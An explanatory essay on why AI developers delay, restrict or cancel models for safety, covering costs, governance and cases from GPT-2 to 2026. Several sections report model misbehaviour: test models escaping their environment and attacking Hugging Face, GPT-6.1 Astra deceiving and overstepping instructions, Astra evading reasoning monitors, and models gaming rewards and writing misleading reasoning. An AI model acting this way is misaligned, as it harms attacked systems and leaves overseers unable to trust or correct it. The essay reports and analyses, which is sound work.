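# Why AI developers hold back profitable models on safety grounds, and what it costs them

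## What it means to hold back an AI model, and who decides

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a new AI model it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). According to Gangwar (2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*), the model would have been a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had launched earlier in September, especially at handling tasks without human help.

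Companies that develop advanced AI models spend very large sums building them and normally start selling them soon afterwards. Occasionally a developer holds a model back, meaning that it delays, restricts or cancels the release of a finished or nearly finished model it could have sold, and gives safety as the reason. Even with a stated reason, the announcement doesn't settle what the decision cost the company, why the company made it, or whose interests governed it. These questions are connected, because a decision that cost nothing is poor evidence of conscience, and people with no money at stake may find it easier to forgo a profit than people whose own wealth depends on it.

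### Degrees of holding back

Holding back a model can mean anything from launching it late to never running it again, and the income a developer gives up varies accordingly.

The mildest form of holding back a model is a delay for more testing. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities in GPT-6 Astra, which was then unreleased. It expanded its safety testing and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). "Critical" is a level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the internal policy that sets precautions based on a model's risks. With the right tools, a model at that level can find unknown security flaws in well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI launched Astra on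 3 September.

A developer that delays a model gives up sales during the delay, though it recovers some of them later from customers who waited. But AI models become outdated quickly. Azhar (2026) noted in *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* that more than 80% of revenue at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, comes from models six months old or less. (An S-1 is the document a US company files before it sells shares to the public.) If a model sells well for about six months, and its successor or a rival's model still arrives on schedule, a one-month delay removes about a sixth of the model's best selling time. If the successor is also delayed by a month, the developer loses much less.

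A developer can also release a model to any paying customer but add safeguards (filters, monitoring and refusals) that block some of what the model could otherwise do. OpenAI did this with GPT-6 Astra after the testing, and its *Safety overview* (2026) describes significantly stronger protections against harmful cyber actions by the model. The developer keeps most of the income but loses customers who wanted the blocked functions, some of whom had good reasons, such as professional network testers. It also pays to run the filters and employ people to monitor them.

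Under restricted access, only chosen organisations get the model, often on special terms. OpenAI first released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations through its Daybreak Access programme. Even after the wider launch, it planned to keep the strongest cyber capabilities for a small group of trusted testers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The head start was meant to let businesses address vulnerabilities, and Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) likened it to Anthropic's earlier restricted release of its Mythos model. Anthropic has since made restricted release a regular practice. On 1 September it launched Claude Fable 5.1 and reserved a sister model, Mythos 5.1, for hand-picked organisations, according to *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026). A developer that restricts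 access gives up the mass market but may still earn income, possibly a lot, from the chosen organisations.

A model restricted to internal use brings in no sales from outsiders, but it can still be valuable to its owner because staff can use it to write code and run experiments. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interpreted the filing to mean that Anthropic's core business plan is recursive self-improvement (using AI to build better AI), and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. For a company with that plan, the lost sales have to be weighed against the value of using the model internally.

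A developer that cancels a model gives up the sales for good, and if it switches the model off, it also loses the benefits of using the model internally. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI deactivated an unreleased, unnamed model that had played a key role in a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI also cancelled the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, but Gangwar pointed out that a later launch remained possible, so the cancellation may prove to be a long delay.

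Refusing a particular customer or use doesn't fit neatly on this scale, because the model may be on general release to everyone else. The developer directly loses one contract, or one kind of contract, but the indirect loss can be greater if the customer is powerful. The US Department of War designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and on 27 August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation, according to the chronology in *Anthropic IPO Preview*. A developer that refuses a government risks similar treatment, and months in court even if it wins.

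The steps are ordered from lightest to heaviest restriction, but a heavier restriction doesn't always cost the developer more. Delaying a bestselling model by six months could easily cost more than cancelling a minor one.

### How a release earns money

Developers mostly sell access to a model and keep the model itself on computers they own or rent. An individual pays a monthly subscription for an app such as ChatGPT. A software company connects its own product to the model through an application programming interface (API) and pays for the amount of text the model reads and writes. A large firm signs an enterprise contract that covers many employees. According to Axios, the plan for GPT-6 Astra used all three channels, with Plus and Pro subscriptions, Business and Enterprise plans, and access for API developers. Developers could also sell advertising, though Anthropic's founders have ruled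 it out for Claude. They told investors that advertising targets would create pressure to optimise for engagement, as Vonk (2026) reported in *Anthropic goes public*.

A developer that holds back its best model probably loses revenue first from customers who pay per use, since they can send their next request to a rival. Subscribers and firms with contracts may take longer to leave. Anthropic is exposed to such losses because, by Vonk's account, a large share of its revenue comes from a limited number of customers and sales channels. Kahn (2026) stressed in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that those customers can leave at any time, while the company remains bound by multi-billion-dollar commitments to buy computing power.

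Anthropic's revenue has grown quickly. *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) puts it at $4.7 billion for the first quarter of 2026 and $11.6 billion for the second, and Vonk puts it at $17.0 billion for the third. Williams calculated that the company needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup what it has promised to spend on computing.

By the time a release decision comes, the developer has already paid to train the model. Training means running thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and no decision about the finished model brings that money back. Economists call it a sunk cost. The opportunity cost of holding back, meaning the profit given up by not taking the best alternative, therefore leaves training out altogether. It compares two futures:

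*monthly cost of holding back = (income from the new model − cost of running it) − (income from the old model if it stays on sale − cost of running that)*

Suppose, with invented figures, that a company has spent $1 billion training a new model. The model would bring in $600 million a month and cost $250 million a month to run, for a monthly profit of $350 million. If the company holds it back, most customers stay with the old model, which brings in $500 million and costs $200 million to run, for a profit of $300 million. Holding back therefore costs $50 million a month. That is far less than the $600 million in sales that might appear in a headline, and the $1 billion spent on training doesn't affect the figure. Now suppose a rival launches something better, and the old model's income drops to $300 million with running costs of $120 million. Holding back then costs $170 million a month.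 The cost depends heavily on what competitors do in the meantime, which the company can't know when it decides.

Releasing a model can lose money through accidents, lawsuits or customers who leave after a bad experience, so a full account subtracts those expected losses from the gains of releasing. A developer also owes its suppliers for chips whether or not a model goes on sale, but it can use the held-back model's chips for other work, so that money isn't necessarily wasted.

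A company that stops work on a model before training is complete can still save part of the cost. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced a pause in some of its model work over safety concerns on 18 August 2026, days after Anthropic insisted that its precautions were solid enough for it to carry on.

### Who decides, and what each of them holds

In an ordinary company, executives decide whether to launch a product, the board of directors oversees the executives, and the shareholders elect the board. People outside management therefore influence a release mainly through the power to appoint and dismiss people. When Anthropic first described its arrangements in detail, it listed the usual ties between directors and shareholders: shareholders elect directors, can remove them, and can sue them for breach of duty, and directors are often paid in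 shares. These ties push directors to put the shareholders' financial interests first.

Shares are the common form of equity, an ownership stake whose value rises and falls with the company's. Founders and senior executives usually hold a lot of it, many employees hold some, investors buy it, and directors may receive it as pay. Anthropic, one of the leading developers, was valued at $1.5 trillion at its public offering in November 2026, according to *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026). If holding back a model cut that value by one per cent, the owners would together lose $15 billion, at least on paper. Those owners now include members of the public, since the offering sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026), or about $93.5 billion in total.

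Employees do the safety testing and also stand to profit from a launch. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, divided Anthropic's employees into true believers, effective altruists and "IPO hopefuls". Effective altruists belong to a movement that tries to do the most good it can with its money and careers, and many of them worry about AI. The same person could presumably fit all three descriptions.

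Some developers have deliberately changed the usual arrangement. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must by law weigh a stated public purpose alongside the shareholders' financial interests. Anthropic is one, and its stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The legal form lets directors consider harm to outsiders when they decide, in Anthropic's own example, whether to deploy a particular AI system. It doesn't dictate their decision, and the company conceded that the form alone gives the public no way to hold directors to account. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that investors may still value the shares lower because of this legal form.

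Anthropic addressed the gap by bringing in trustees. A trustee holds property or a power for the benefit of other people, or for a stated purpose, and may not use it for personal gain. The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust own no stake in the company and elect a majority of its directors. OpenAI has a nonprofit foundation, whose board members might be expected to play a similar role. But a foundation can own shares in a company even if its board members don't, which gives the foundation a financial interest in how the company performs.

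The cover pages of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) set out an unusual separation of votes from money, and Vonk matched the classes of shares to their holders after the offering:

| Who | Formal say | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|
| Seven co-founders, including the chief executive and the president | 50.1% of votes on general shareholder matters, and the choice of three of the seven directors | None from the special share that carries these votes |
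| Five trustees | The choice of four of the seven directors | None |
| Employees | A vote on a few narrow matters through a special class of shares | None from that class, but they also have regular shares |
| Public investors | One vote per share, which generally cannot change an outcome | Full |
| Amazon and Google | None | Full |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | None | 6.5% of all stock |

The people who bought shares in November could therefore lose a lot of money if Anthropic makes an expensive safety decision, and they have almost no way to prevent one. The founders gave them some warning in a letter published with the prospectus, which said the company might move more slowly for safety even at a competitive disadvantage. Their example, as Vonk recounts, was a model they had at first held back from wide release because of its cyber capabilities. Mowshowitz, who read the same filing,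 thought Anthropic was playing down its willingness to accept real costs for safety so that it would sound as much like a normal company as possible.

Observers explain decisions to hold back a model in three main ways. The first is that the people in charge believe a release would do serious harm, and they accept a loss to prevent it. The second is that the company wants publicity. By calling its model too dangerous to sell, it advertises both the model's power and its own scruples, and it expects to earn more from the attention than it gives up in sales. The third is that the company would have held the model back anyway for ordinary business reasons, because the model was too expensive to run, too unreliable for paying customers or too likely to land the company in court.

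## Models held back for safety reasons, 2019 to 2026

All three explanations have to account for the same events. In the earliest well-known case, OpenAI held back a model that it eventually released for free. Nearly all the commercially important cases occurred between April and September 2026.

### Early cases, 2019 to 2025

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a piece of writing for several paragraphs, but withheld the full version. It said that people might misuse the model, for example to mass-produce fake news and spam. This was unusual because AI researchers normally publish a finished model with its paper so that others can check the work and build on it. OpenAI instead released more capable versions gradually. Shevlane's doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, which draws on 42 interviews with members of the AI research community, calls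 this a "staged release".

OpenAI first released a version of GPT-2 about a twelfth the size of the largest. It released two bigger versions in May and August, after sharing them with selected research groups, and the full model on 5 November, almost nine months after the announcement. By then, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The delay could limit misuse only until someone else built an equivalent model. Shevlane covers an undergraduate's reproduction of GPT-2 and its eventual replication. Some critics dismissed the episode as publicity. OpenAI lost no direct sales by waiting, since GPT-2 was free to download.

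With its next model, GPT-3, OpenAI stopped releasing copies and instead gave researchers and developers access through an online platform. A company that keeps its model on its own computers can admit customers gradually and cut them off, which it can't do once people have downloaded a copy. The restricted releases of 2026 all rely on this control.

Google announced LaMDA, a conversational model, in May 2021 and kept it largely to its own staff. From August 2022 some members of the public could try a few narrow demonstrations, but Google offered no open-ended chatbot before OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI work, told employees that December that wrong answers posed a bigger risk to Google's reputation than to a start-up's, so the company was moving more cautiously. This concern was partly for users and partly for Google itself, so LaMDA fits the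 definition of a safety hold less well than GPT-2 does. In February 2023 Google announced Bard, a chatbot that ran on a version of LaMDA, and in March it opened Bard to users in the US and UK.

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. The company first disclosed this decision in March 2023, in a statement of its views on AI safety. It said it hadn't wanted to speed up progress in AI capabilities, but was now willing to deploy Claude because the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Claude went on sale days later, about a year after training and more than three months after ChatGPT's launch. Because the disclosure came so late, Anthropic itself is the main source for this account.

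In 2025 OpenAI twice postponed an open-weight model, one whose weights (the numbers it learns in training) anyone may download and run. In June, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked for more time for reasons unrelated to safety, describing the model as "unexpected and quite amazing". On 11 July, shortly before the new launch date, he postponed it again for additional safety tests and a review of high-risk areas. According to the OECD's *OpenAI Delays Release of Open-Source AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2025), the second postponement was indefinite, and Altman stressed that a company can't take weights back after releasing them. Aidan Clark, who led the open-model team, praised the model's capabilities but said that OpenAI had high standards for an open model. OpenAI released two open-weight models on 5 August.

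### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

The first case of 2026 was Claude Mythos, a model with obvious commercial value. Fortune revealed its existence in March after a data leak, and Anthropic announced it on 7 April as Claude Mythos Preview. In the system card, the developer's report on its tests of the model, Anthropic called Mythos its most capable model to date and wrote that the large increase in capabilities had led it to decide against general release. Its chief concern was cybersecurity, because Mythos was much better than earlier models at finding weaknesses in software and Anthropic thought no existing safeguards were good enough to keep attackers from using that skill.

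Anthropic instead gave the model to chosen organisations through an access scheme called Project Glasswing. The purpose was to let defenders find and repair flaws in important software before attackers could get hold of models with similar skills. At the launch, Anthropic (2026) listed eleven other organisations:

- the cloud and software companies Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft
- the hardware and networking companies Apple, Broadcom, Cisco and Nvidia
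- the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks
- the bank JPMorganChase
- the Linux Foundation, which supports widely used open-source software.

Gerstenhaber (2026), a vice president at Google Cloud, announced on the same day that selected customers could use Mythos Preview through Google Cloud, in a private preview that was part of Glasswing. Everyone else could use only Anthropic's older models.

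In the April statement quoted in Willison's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, Anthropic said it had no plans to make Mythos Preview generally available, but eventually wanted users to be able to deploy "Mythos-class models" safely and at scale. For that it needed safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs, and it planned to refine them first on a forthcoming Opus model that posed less risk. Willison, a software developer without access to the model, found the security risks credible and thought that giving trusted teams extra time was a reasonable trade-off. Other observers saw the restricted release as a marketing exercise.

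Nine weeks after the announcement, on 9 June, Anthropic released a Mythos-class model to the general public as Fable 5. Organisations that already had Mythos Preview got Claude Mythos 5 at the same time. The two products use the same model with different safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*. When Fable 5 users ask for certain kinds of help with hacking, biology or chemistry, the system passes their requests to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model that cannot do much harm with them. It does the same with requests that look like attempts to copy the model's abilities into another model. Mythos 5 users, a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, are exempt from some of these restrictions.

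In an interview for *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026), Dianne Na Penn, Anthropic's head of product management for research, attributed the timing of the release to the company's greater confidence in its guardrails. Penn conceded that the filters would block some harmless requests at first. In early data, at least 95% of Fable sessions ran without a hand-off to Opus, which suggested a modest effect on ordinary customers. Anthropic charged twice as much for Fable 5 as for the standard version of Opus 4.8. Nolan noted that the release came just over a week after Anthropic confidentially filed for its public offering.

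The hold probably lasted longer than nine weeks, because the model already existed when it leaked in March. The nine-week figure also measures how long the public waited for a model of that class, since the June release did not include Mythos Preview itself.

The US government intervened three days after Fable 5 went on sale. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, on national security grounds, and Anthropic switched both models off for everyone late that evening (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). The ban covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad (Fortune, 2026). Toward the end of the month Anthropic got approval to restore some access to Mythos 5. In a letter quoted by Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick credited the company with "significant progress" on the risks. He lifted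 the remaining controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had added more safeguards, and customers got Fable 5 back the next day (Washington Examiner, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*).

Those 19 days don't count as holding back, because Anthropic was obeying an order. But they complicate any comparison of the model's sales before and after its general release.

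Anthropic kept the two-track arrangement when it updated both models on 1 September. The new versions addressed complaints about the originals' cost, data-sharing terms and tendency to refuse requests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). On 6 October the company folded Glasswing, which had begun with a short list of invited partners, into an expanded Cyber Verification Program with three tiers of access. Qualified security professionals can now apply to join, and Anthropic moved existing Glasswing members to a tier called Specialized Access. Members of the programme get the company's most capable models, including Mythos 5.1, with fewer of the filters that block cyber work.

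### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI slowed its work on Astra after a security incident involving other models. In July, OpenAI models under test escaped their test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. In response, OpenAI changed how it trained and tested all its most advanced models. For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, on the latest models it intended to sell. The pause affected some of Astra's training.

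After several days of test results, OpenAI concluded on the night of 6 August that it couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra. It said so publicly the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A model can reach the critical level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws, or by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. OpenAI paused some internal work and planned for government agencies and selected AI safety organisations to test the model.

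Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* suggested that the delay might be the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns. It reported that OpenAI had always intended to sell Astra eventually. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of the delay.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, gave a fuller account. The two-week training pause was over, but the largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as were many smaller jobs that staff had not yet moved to more secure systems. OpenAI prioritized safety research. It also extended its automated monitoring to every use of Astra with tools, such as running code, and estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing needed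 for the work it covered. If staff couldn't dismiss a serious alert as a false alarm within 30 minutes, they were expected to stop the activity. According to Axios, Altman told the newsletter writer Alex Heath that the company's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", meaning that they sometimes acted against their developers' intentions.

The large run resumed on 28 August. It was for future versions of Astra, so the hold affected later models more than the one OpenAI was about to sell.

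On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra met the critical threshold and that it would release the model anyway, because the new safeguards had reduced the risk enough. As part of the evidence, *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests where people tried to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built a test modelled on the Hugging Face incident, in which a model facing very hard tasks could attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the tasks. Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did.

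OpenAI ran these tests itself, under conditions it chose. Even at 91.5%, about one disguised request in twelve got past the model's refusals, so OpenAI put separate filters and monitoring around the model.

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra two days later, starting with the organisations in Daybreak Access, with paying customers due to follow within days. It planned to give more defenders the strongest cyber capabilities afterwards through another programme, Daybreak Blue. Ordinary customers also got the extra monitoring, which OpenAI warned would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that a ChatGPT user may be asked to review a flagged action before the model continues, but for a developer using the API the task stops. OpenAI also admitted that its limits would hinder some businesses and agencies trying to fix their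 own vulnerabilities.

One safety measure worsened during Astra's development. OpenAI reported at the launch that Astra was better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning, which monitors check for signs of bad behaviour. It also reported that Astra could sometimes evade those monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI judged the release acceptable partly because Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol.

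Astra's delay is hard to measure. The model launched 27 days after the August announcement, but OpenAI had given no clear launch date, and ordinary testing might have filled some of that time. On the other hand, the earlier training pause may have set Astra back before anyone outside the company knew of a delay.

During the same weeks, on 14 August, Anthropic published a 186-page risk report and said that a pause on its most capable models wouldn't be necessary if the safeguards in the report were followed. In February it had dropped an earlier commitment to stop training powerful models if their capabilities exceeded its ability to control them. It argued that the world could be less safe if one developer paused while others carried on.

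The report also disclosed an unreleased model, called Model 2, that seemed somewhat more powerful than Mythos 5. Anthropic's staff used both heavily for coding and for generating data. Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2, but it told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it never means to sell (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). Anthropic didn't give safety as the reason, so Model 2 isn't a case of holding back in the sense used here. It does show that a company may train a strong model without ever planning to sell it.

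### GPT-6.1 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon

OpenAI's next decision was more drastic: it cancelled the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. It had launched two other models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, the week before. The Wall Street Journal reported the cancellation on 28 September, and OpenAI confirmed it later that day, according to Ray.

OpenAI's reasons this time were mostly about the model's own conduct, whereas much of the concern in August had been about what criminals might do with Astra. Besides the deception and overreach that Saachi Jain described, Gangwar reported that the model had failed to follow instructions in internal testing and had accessed apps without permission. Filters that screen customers' requests help less against such behavior, because the request itself may be harmless. Jain said the company wanted its models to be safe during internal development as well as after release.

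OpenAI abandoned the GPT-6.1 release and instead released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November. For customers who wanted a better Astra, the cancellation worked much like a delay, since they waited perhaps a month longer than they would have for GPT-6.1.

On 30 September, two days after OpenAI's confirmation, Google announced that it would withhold Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model, from the public "for now" and release it only on restricted terms (Digital Journal, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). That wording left room for a general release later, much as Anthropic's had in April. By then, all three leading American developers had restricted or delayed a flagship model within six months.

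### Employees' warnings in November 2026

By the autumn, some of the people building these models doubted that companies could keep adding safeguards and then releasing them. On 24 November, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be safely released. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates said that both companies had unreleased models far stronger than anything on sale, and that these had become difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests.

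The employees worried mainly about two features of the models. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for passing tests, and a more capable model gets better at earning the reward by cheating, including by getting around safety restrictions. The most advanced models had also begun to hide their reasoning or write misleading versions of it for the people checking them. Both problems could undermine the evidence a company uses to declare a model safe enough to sell. OpenAI's case for releasing Astra, for example, relied heavily on how the model had behaved in tests.

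Employees disagreed about what to do next. Some thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether. Another proposal was to keep the strongest models inside the companies and give outsiders the benefit through particular products, for instance in science or mathematics. There is a partial precedent for this, since an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. People with direct knowledge of the models also told Mills they feared executives would put profits ahead of safety.

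An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson questioned whether withholding a model from customers was enough: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." On this view, the company's responsibility begins in training and includes its own use of its models. The spokesperson said Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow more security work, and might hold back "even when it costs us".

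Axios had more than two dozen sources, which is a lot for a story of this kind, but they were anonymous and not chosen at random, so their number can't show how common the view is among the companies' thousands of employees. Neither company announced that it was cancelling a specific model in response. The article is better evidence of a serious internal argument than of a new decision to hold a model back.

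### How long the holds lasted

Most of the cases were delays or restrictions, and few were permanent. In six of the eight main cases below, the public eventually got the model or a closely related one. The wait ranged from under four weeks to almost two years, and in 2026 it was weeks. GPT-6.1 Astra is the only one of the eight whose planned launch the developer cancelled.

This table probably leaves out some permanent holds. Outsiders learn of a delay by the time the model launches, but a company can drop a model without telling anyone. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra became public only through a press report, and the public learned of the first Claude about a year late. The table omits the unnamed model that OpenAI deactivated after the Hugging Face incident, because nobody outside the company knows whether OpenAI ever planned to sell it.

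| Model | Hold began | Form of holding back | Duration | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (OpenAI) | February 2019 | Staged release | Almost nine months | Full model free to download, November 2019 |
| LaMDA (Google) | May 2021 | Mostly internal use, with small public trials | About 22 months | Basis of the Bard chatbot, March 2023 |
| First Claude (Anthropic) | Spring 2022 | Internal use | About a year | Claude on sale, March 2023 |
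| Open-weight model (OpenAI) | July 2025, after a June delay for other reasons | Delay | Three and a half weeks | Two models free to download, August 2025 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | 7 April 2026 | Restricted access | Nine weeks until a public model of the same class | Fable 5 on general release, 9 June; Mythos models still restricted |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 7 August 2026 | Delay, then limits on cyber capabilities | Just under four weeks | Launched 3 September |
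| GPT-6.1 Astra (OpenAI) | 28 September 2026 | Cancelled launch | No release | GPT-6.2 models followed in November |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 30 September 2026 | Restricted access | Open-ended | Withheld from the public "for now" |

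## The view that holding back is a sacrifice made out of concern

The simplest explanation, and the one the companies give, is that they thought a model could do serious harm and gave up income to prevent it. Anthropic's spokesperson told Axios in November 2026 that the company might hold back "even when it costs us". Ray reported that OpenAI said GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) added that the model had scored poorly on alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developers intend. Jackson thought OpenAI deserved a fair amount of credit for the decision, though he would rather a private company didn't make such decisions alone.

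In a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the attack on Hugging Face had alarmed him because OpenAI's models acted as a swarm and went after targets nobody had told them to attack (Amodei, 2026). The damage was small, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the whole internet through a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

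On this view, the people in charge of an AI company count the losses a model could cause outsiders. If they believe those losses could be very large, giving up some sales can be a reasonable trade. Suppose, with invented figures, that releasing a model would earn $100 million but add a one-in-a-thousand chance of $300 billion in damage. The expected damage is $300 million, so a company that counted everyone's losses would hold the model back. A company that counted only its own losses might well release it, because most of the damage would fall on other people.

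### Reasons to believe the companies

Some of Anthropic's founders were worried about AI before there was much money in it. Amodei says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that he began working on the risks in 2016. That year he and colleagues including Chris Olah, another future Anthropic founder, published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper on how AI systems might cause accidents. Future founders were also involved when OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in 2019. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* attributes that decision to OpenAI's policy team under Jack Clark, who argued for it in public, while Amodei led the researchers who built the model. Clark co-founded Anthropic two years later.

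This history makes it hard to argue that Anthropic's founders invented their concern about safety to sell Claude. It is weaker evidence of how much profit they would give up for safety, since OpenAI was never going to charge for GPT-2. People can also keep a belief while becoming less willing to give up profit for it, and some employees at both companies now fear that their executives will put profit first.

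Supporters can also point to written policies that set conditions for release in advance. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, sorted models into levels by how dangerous their abilities were and listed the protections each level needed. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied the stricter protections of the third level because it couldn't rule out that the model would help people make chemical or biological weapons. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework works similarly, and OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra because of the framework's "critical" level.

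Such a policy helps because staff choose the thresholds before they know how much money a particular model would bring in, so they have less reason to make them lenient. An executive who later wants to ignore a threshold has to break or rewrite a public promise, and outsiders can notice either.

Anthropic also warned investors that it wouldn't always put their profits first. On the cover of its registration statement, it cited its legal duty to "balance the pecuniary interests of our stockholders" with other interests, including those of people its conduct affects. The founders were more specific in their letter, where they warned of a possible competitive disadvantage. Mowshowitz titled one section of his commentary on the filing "Anthropic Does Not Fully Maximize Profits".

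Shareholders who bought after reading these warnings will find it harder to argue that the company misled them if it later holds back a profitable model. But companies put many warnings in their prospectuses about things that may never happen, because a warning protects them from lawsuits. The founders evidently wanted to keep the option of sacrificing profit, which is not the same as promising to do it.

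Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had at many points "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission. He had given examples in October, saying that Anthropic had held Mythos back for four months and turned away firms under Chinese control, according to Constantin's *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top* (2026). Four months is about twice the nine weeks between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the launch of Fable 5. He was probably counting from February, before the public knew the model existed.

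Mowshowitz, who often criticizes Anthropic but also gives it credit, wrote in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that he appreciated some of the things it had done at substantial cost, and called others deeply disappointing. He added in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that circumstances sometimes force Anthropic's choices in ways that aren't obvious. This makes its sacrifices hard to identify, because a forced choice can look generous from outside.

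### The pause commitment

The best evidence against this view is that Anthropic rewrote the promise that would have cost it the most to keep. Its 2023 policy committed it to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could build models before it could follow the safety procedures they required. Except in extreme emergencies, the commitment applied regardless of what rivals did.

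Anthropic then made the policy more conditional in stages. The October 2024 version allowed it to consider weaker safeguards if a rival was passing the same danger threshold without equivalent protections. Version 3.0, in February 2026, removed the general commitment to pause. Anthropic would now delay a dangerous model "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead", a phrase that Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals* took from Axios. Anthropic now considers its lead over rivals as well as whether its safeguards are ready, and it may proceed if it doesn't believe that lead is significant.

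TBPN Digest's *Anthropic dials back core safety commitments, citing competitive pressure* (2026) listed stalled federal regulation as a second reason for the change. Anthropic itself argued that it is risky for a careful developer to stop while others continue, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research on the most advanced models.

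Whether that argument works depends on how rivals respond. If a careful developer has a 1% chance of causing a disaster and a careless one has a 3% chance, the total risk is about 4%. If the careful developer pauses and nothing else changes, the risk falls to 3%. The pause makes the world less safe only if it raises the risk from the careless developer by more than one percentage point, perhaps because that developer wins the customers or has nobody left to show it better methods. This could happen, but Anthropic would have to show that the increase would be that large, and the company has an obvious financial interest in concluding that it would.

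Amodei describes how a leading company can make its rivals safer, a process he calls a "race to the top". When Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, some job candidates choose the company because of it. Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and those companies then tend to adopt the practice too. He concedes that this works better when Anthropic is ahead, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. If he is right, Anthropic would lose influence as well as revenue during a long pause, so even an executive who cared only about safety might hesitate to pause. Mowshowitz doubts that the trade-off is worthwhile, because he considers even Anthropic's safety standards woefully inadequate.

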